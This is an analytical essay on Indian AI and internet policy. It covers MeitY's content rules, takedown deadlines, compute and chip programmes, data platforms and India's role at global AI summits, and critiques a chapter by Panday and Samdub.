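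The amendments partly address her complaint about stretching the rules, because the rules now explicitly mention AI-generated content. They also create a new difficulty, because it is harder for a company to build a filter that detects illegal images than to label every synthetic one. Whether a fake video of a politician is satire or criminal impersonation depends on context, and a cautious company will probably block both.

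In the same month the government cut the time for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three, according to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026). The limit for sensitive content is two hours, according to Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026). Short deadlines are easiest to justify for deepfakes and intimate images posted without consent, which can do most of their damage within hours, but the three-hour limit applies to unlawful posts in general. In that time a company can do little more than check that an order is genuine, and it has a strong incentive to comply before questioning the order. The Manila Principles would have let the company wait for a judge's ruling before removing the content.

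Panday had expected the government to tighten its control over technology companies during the 2024 election year. Instead, it loosened its control over AI models within days. It did tighten control over content, but the two changes that did so came long after the vote, so the election can't be the whole explanation.

### The draft of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed requiring intermediaries to follow its written advisories, clarifications, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines on their legal duties. Intermediaries that did not comply would risk losing safe harbour. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that this would give MeitY a "sweeping power", according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026).

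Under the draft, each direction would have to state its legal basis and scope and be consistent with the Act and the existing rules. But these requirements do not restrict the subjects the ministry may address, and no independent body would review a direction before it took effect, according to an analysis on the legal site TaxGuru.

MeitY could drop the March 2024 advisory's permission requirement with little fuss because nobody had been strictly obliged to obey it. Had the draft been law at the time, a company that released a model without permission would have put its safe harbour at risk. It could have argued that nothing in the IT Rules allowed the ministry to demand permission, and it might well have won, but the risk would have remained while the case went on. Panday's description of the advisory as a mandate was legally too strong when she wrote it, but it would be much more accurate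 if the draft became law.

MeitY extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY proposes amendments to IT Rules, 2021 to mandate compliance* (2026). In August an official said the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry does not seem to have done so by early December.

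The ministry has kept issuing advisories. During protests in October 2026, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). Critics may understandably not want such requests to become orders, but advisories can also protect users. In December, MeitY asked platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the people affected, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Panday had asked for similar openness in 2016, though the new advisory leaves out the Section 69A blocking orders she was writing about. Platforms can ignore this advisory too until the draft takes effect.

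### The Digital India Act

Panday also expected a larger reform, the Digital India Act, which MeitY announced in 2022 as a replacement for the Information Technology Act. MeitY had published no draft when she wrote, so she relied on a presentation of the proposal, which treated the harms of AI mainly as a problem of misinformation. She thought the law would probably include provisions on algorithmic accountability and transparency, and on human oversight of algorithmic decisions. According to Chambers' *Investing in AI in India*, the law might also have made AI tools a separate category, and so settled whether a chatbot is an intermediary.

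The Act of 2000 has not yet been replaced. After the 2024 election, unnamed sources said that the new government planned a Digital India Bill to deal with deepfakes, according to a notice on the government's Digital India site. But in November 2026 officials were still discussing amendments to the Act, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). In these early discussions, they were considering whether to end automatic safe harbour for social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts, and to keep it only for services that carry messages between people without interfering. A senior official argued that a platform that ranks posts is "no longer just a pipeline". The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to a chatbot that writes its own answers.

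## India's AI industrial policy and its role in global forums

In their 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute, Panday and Mila Samdub call India's move into AI "more reactive than strategic". They argue that different government agencies respond with separate schemes to events abroad, such as the trade conflict between the United States and China.

Many of these schemes are labelled "sovereign AI", which means they aim for national control over AI models, computing capacity and data. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister behind the AI advisory, said in late 2023 that India should not settle for an AI industry driven by Google, Meta and local startups. Panday and Samdub trace this goal to the Modi government's doctrine of national self-reliance. They doubt that the doctrine suits AI, because every AI system depends on a long chain of suppliers and India is weak at several points in the chain.

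The thesis that India's policies are "reactive" fits awkwardly with the chapter's description of the government's interest in ethics and responsibility as "a strategic maneuver" that gives it more control over AI development. A government can improvise and still use each occasion to gain power, which is probably the intended meaning. But "reactive" then describes some of India's policies much better than others.

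### Computing power and chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In 2023 the Indian government launched AIRAWAT, a supercomputer in Pune that rents computing time to startups and researchers. The government built its own machine to avoid depending on Amazon or Microsoft, though the chips came from Nvidia, another American company. AIRAWAT had 656 GPUs, while Meta and Microsoft trained their models on machines with more than ten thousand. That comparison comes from a January 2022 news report cited in the chapter, so the gap was probably wider by 2024. The authors acknowledge that AIRAWAT's prices were competitive and that it might give Indian companies access to scarce GPUs they could not get elsewhere.

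MeitY had also proposed a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, to be run in partnership with private companies. Panday and Samdub expected this to leave the existing distribution of power largely unchanged. The conglomerates Reliance and Tata already had deals with Nvidia to build data centres, and Yotta, part of a real estate group, had ordered $1 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs.

India was even further from making such chips itself. The government was offering about $10 billion in incentives, which would cover up to half the cost of a fabrication plant, but none existed yet. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had pulled out of the best-known project. The planned plants would make simpler chips for phones and cars. India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, but nearly all of them work for foreign companies.

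The government has since done more to expand computing than the chapter might have led readers to expect. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time). By March 2026 the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, which startups and academics can rent for about 65 rupees an hour, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). That is 58 times AIRAWAT's total and about one and a half times the cluster MeitY had proposed. The government had also approved ten semiconductor units, though much work remains between approving a plant and producing chips in it.

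But the count of "onboarded" GPUs can include chips that have not yet been installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that in June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then. The chips are also spread among 15 suppliers, and a company training a large model needs thousands of them wired closely together. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised use by August 2026. That would keep 38,231 chips busy for only about ten days. The figure may leave out the companies building large models, which the government lists separately, but the number of chips is still a poor guide to how much computing people get.

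Spending has been slow too. By February 2026 the agency running the mission had received about 4 billion rupees, or 3.9% of the budget, according to the website veda.ng, which cites a reply to Parliament.

The mission has not ended India's dependence on foreign suppliers. The government acknowledges in a release on the Digital India site that one country makes most of the world's GPUs. The mission's private suppliers were likely to sell computing capacity to global firms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Those sales might keep the suppliers in business if the subsidies end, but foreign customers would compete with Indian startups for the same chips.

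The evidence that the mission favours national champions is weak. IANS reported that of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to startups and small businesses, and 27 to academics and researchers. The programme is therefore open to more than a handful of conglomerates, although a few companies could still have received most of the computing, since the number of projects does not show how much each one received.

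Vipra (2025), in *Towards AI sovereignty*, reaches a verdict similar to Panday and Samdub's, but kinder. Vipra credits India with significant progress in computing capacity, connectivity and the basics of data protection, but finds that a lack of strategic coherence hampers its pursuit of AI sovereignty. Panday and Samdub found much more to criticise in data protection. Vipra's support for their view isn't entirely independent, since their chapter cites earlier work on computing that Vipra co-wrote for the AI Now Institute. "Incoherent" seems a better description of the computing programme than "reactive", because the government proposed a large pool of GPUs in 2023 and then went ahead with such a pool.

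### Data platforms and companies that can compete abroad

Many Indian officials and technologists think data matters more than computing power. Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, wants Indian developers to take small or open-source models and train them further on good local data. The government's plans included an India Datasets Platform, a single exchange through which researchers and companies could use anonymised data from government departments. Chandrasekhar said only Indian startups would have access. The proposed office would both run and regulate the exchange, a conflict of roles that would be a concern for people whose data it held.

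Panday and Samdub agree that this "public goods" approach produced results in identity and payments, but they aren't sure what it offers AI. Their economic objection is that when the state pays for a platform, its spending creates a protected home market for the companies that use it. These companies may replace imports in India, but Panday and Samdub see little hope of them succeeding abroad, where they would have no such subsidies or protection.

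The worry is reasonable, but the chapter does not follow any company through the process. Governments often protect young industries in the hope that they will learn to compete, and some of those industries do. India's UPI agreements with other countries show that foreign governments want some of its systems, but they do not show that Indian companies can win customers in those countries.

The current platform, AIKosh, had 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models in February 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Users had made 26,000 downloads by December 2025, only about three for each item on the platform in February. A few very useful datasets could still justify the effort, but these figures do little to resolve the authors' doubts.

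In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government should put data ahead of computing. Computing takes more than 40% of the mission's budget, although chips age quickly and the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year regardless of what India spends. India's real advantage, he says, is its languages. This is a good reason to pay people to record speech and text that hardly exist online, but a less persuasive reason to cut spending on computing, since a startup that needs GPUs now can't wait several years for them to get cheaper.

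In their chapter, Panday and Samdub also see language technology as the best fit between public policy and private business. Through a programme called Bhashini, MeitY provides language data to companies building tools for Indian users, many of whom cannot read well and would benefit from voice services. In early 2024 most Indian language models were built on foreign ones. The startup Sarvam AI, for example, had based its Hindi model on Meta's technology. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the government had chosen 20 "indigenous" model proposals to support, including two from Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Panday and Samdub had thought that Indian developers would mostly fill a niche in local languages. That may still be true, but Indian companies now seem to be doing more of the model-building themselves.

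### A policy that overlooks the IT industry

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, set the country's direction on AI in a 2018 strategy called #AIForAll. The strategy focused on healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport, and aimed to combine economic growth with social inclusion. Panday and Samdub object that this focus has little to do with how India's technology companies earn most of their money, which is by selling services to businesses, many of them abroad.

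They cite a survey of more than seventy Indian startups working on generative AI. Of these, 30% worked on code and data, 27% on audio and video, and only 21% on text and chatbots. The authors conclude that most were making software components for business customers. This is plausible, but the categories describe what a product does, not who buys it. An audio startup, for example, might be building the kind of voice service that the authors expect to help people who can't read.

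Their evidence about the large outsourcing companies is better. Infosys was adding Nvidia's AI software to the services it sells to businesses, and Wipro planned to spend $1 billion on AI and train all 250,000 of its employees. AI also threatens the industry by automating the back-office work that clients pay Indian companies to do. Yet the authors found that AI policy barely addressed the industry's needs. ECIPE's *AI and India's National Interest*, a think tank paper that cites the chapter, also warns that rivals that are rapidly adopting AI are putting pressure on Indian IT companies.

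The government could reply that Infosys and Wipro can pay for their own training, while a village clinic can't. That is a fair reason to spend public money on the clinic, but the spending does little for outsourcing workers who may lose their jobs.

### "Regulatory grandstanding"

Panday and Samdub describe a government that claims leadership on AI ethics while its rules are superficial and often contradictory. In April 2023, Chandrasekhar said India would not regulate AI, to avoid holding back innovation. Two months later, he called for regulation to prevent harm to users.

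NITI Aayog's principles for "responsible AI", published in 2021, have a different weakness. They cover safety, equality, inclusion, privacy, transparency, accountability and "positive human values". Companies would regulate themselves where the risk was low, and the government "may mandate" responsible practices where it was high. But NITI Aayog did not say which uses were high-risk, so companies could not tell from the principles whether to expect any rules.

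In 2022 NITI Aayog applied the principles to DigiYatra, a scheme that uses face recognition to identify passengers at Indian airports, and recommended a strong legal framework for personal data. The authors write that this advice was not put into practice at the airports, where the scheme operated without transparency or accountability and enrolled people without their consent. Their evidence on consent is a January 2024 report in *The Hindu* about security staff signing up travellers. One news report can't show how common this was, but it illustrates that airports are not obliged to adopt the safeguards NITI Aayog recommends. Travellers could not rely on the DPDP Act either, because it was not yet in force.

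The government has since changed its position on regulation again. In December 2025 it told Parliament that existing laws and regulators were enough and that India did not yet need a single AI law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, said AI's risks now called for a law. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he had promised a consultation paper on AI safety within a month. The paper was late by 6 December, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to those developments.

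This is very reactive policymaking, but that isn't always a fault. AI advanced a great deal in 2026, and a minister who refused to reconsider would have been more difficult to defend. The delay is harder to excuse, because AI will keep changing and the government could revise its proposals after hearing from the public.

The law's rules for the state will matter as much as whether it passes. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that the law should hold the government to the same standard as business. That would address the chapter's criticism that permissive rules let both the state and companies process people's data with impunity. The preprint *India's AI Policy Landscape* likewise finds that current policy sets out the state's discretion more fully than it does safeguards.

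### Speaking for the Global South

India had several chances to present itself as a leader on AI in 2023. It hosted the G20, the group of major economies, and Modi called for a global framework on AI ethics and warned about algorithmic bias at the accompanying business summit. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, Chandrasekhar stressed safety and international governance, and India signed a declaration on AI risks with 27 other countries. In December, India hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of governments, which declared AI for sustainable farming a new priority.

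In their AI Now Institute chapter, Panday and Samdub interpret this partly as a bid for markets and standing. NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy proposed making India an "AI garage for 40% of the world", meaning the poorer countries often called the Global South. India would develop solutions to problems it shares with these countries, then sell the solutions abroad. Panday and Samdub think this development model looks appealing internationally but increases inequality at home, where the state pays for infrastructure that private companies profit from. They also note that 2024 was an election year in India and that AI announcements were partly aimed at voters.

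But a country can look for customers and still represent others' interests. A farming tool designed for an Indian village might well suit a Kenyan village better than one designed in California. The chapter shows that India had commercial motives, but it doesn't cover whether other governments in the Global South wanted India to represent them.

Panday's main recorded statements on global forums since then come from June 2025, when she moderated the panel "Should WSIS End?" in Norway. WSIS, the World Summit on the Information Society, is a UN process begun in the early 2000s that covers internet governance and digital development. Her colleague Milton Mueller argued for ending it, and the Internet Governance Project had invited the same debate in CircleID's *Should WSIS End?*. Panday did not take a side. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Giganet Annual Academic Symposium* (2025),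 she asked how far governance shared among governments, companies and civil society had redistributed power. She also said WSIS was meant to be about cooperation but avoided serious issues for fear of upsetting people, and asked whether other forums might be more willing to take them on.

These questions would suit the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South, according to *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation. Neither Panday's archive at the Internet Governance Project nor her Tech Policy Press profile lists any work by her on the summit.

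Calling the summit "grandstanding" understates the case for it. Hindustan Times' *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (2026) argued that India could put the Global South's views at the centre of a summit series that other governments and companies had used to advance their own positions. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that because India is not pushing the frontier of AI, its more immediate concerns are spreading the technology more widely and managing the consequences. On this view, the focus on farming and healthcare is sensible for a mostly rural country, although Panday and Samdub found it out of step with Indian business.

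Critics doubted that the summit would do much for the people it was supposed to help. Before it took place, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate warned in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that these summits have no permanent institution behind them, usually end in joint declarations, and risk becoming places for large technology companies to lobby. Afterwards, Kalia (2026) wrote in *We need to remove the halo around AI* that evidence, specifics and the communities themselves had been missing from the summit. She interviewed Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, who said that India's "market-first" approach had let technology companies expand surveillance without safeguards.

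The organisers included critics to some extent. According to the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, an AI governance meeting that brought together different groups was an official satellite event. But it also reported that the main proceedings largely left out the critical discussions held at a civil society gathering alongside the summit. Indian outsourcing workers and people enrolled in face-recognition schemes have a direct stake in those discussions, and a government that wants to speak for the Global South could start by giving them a place on the main programme.
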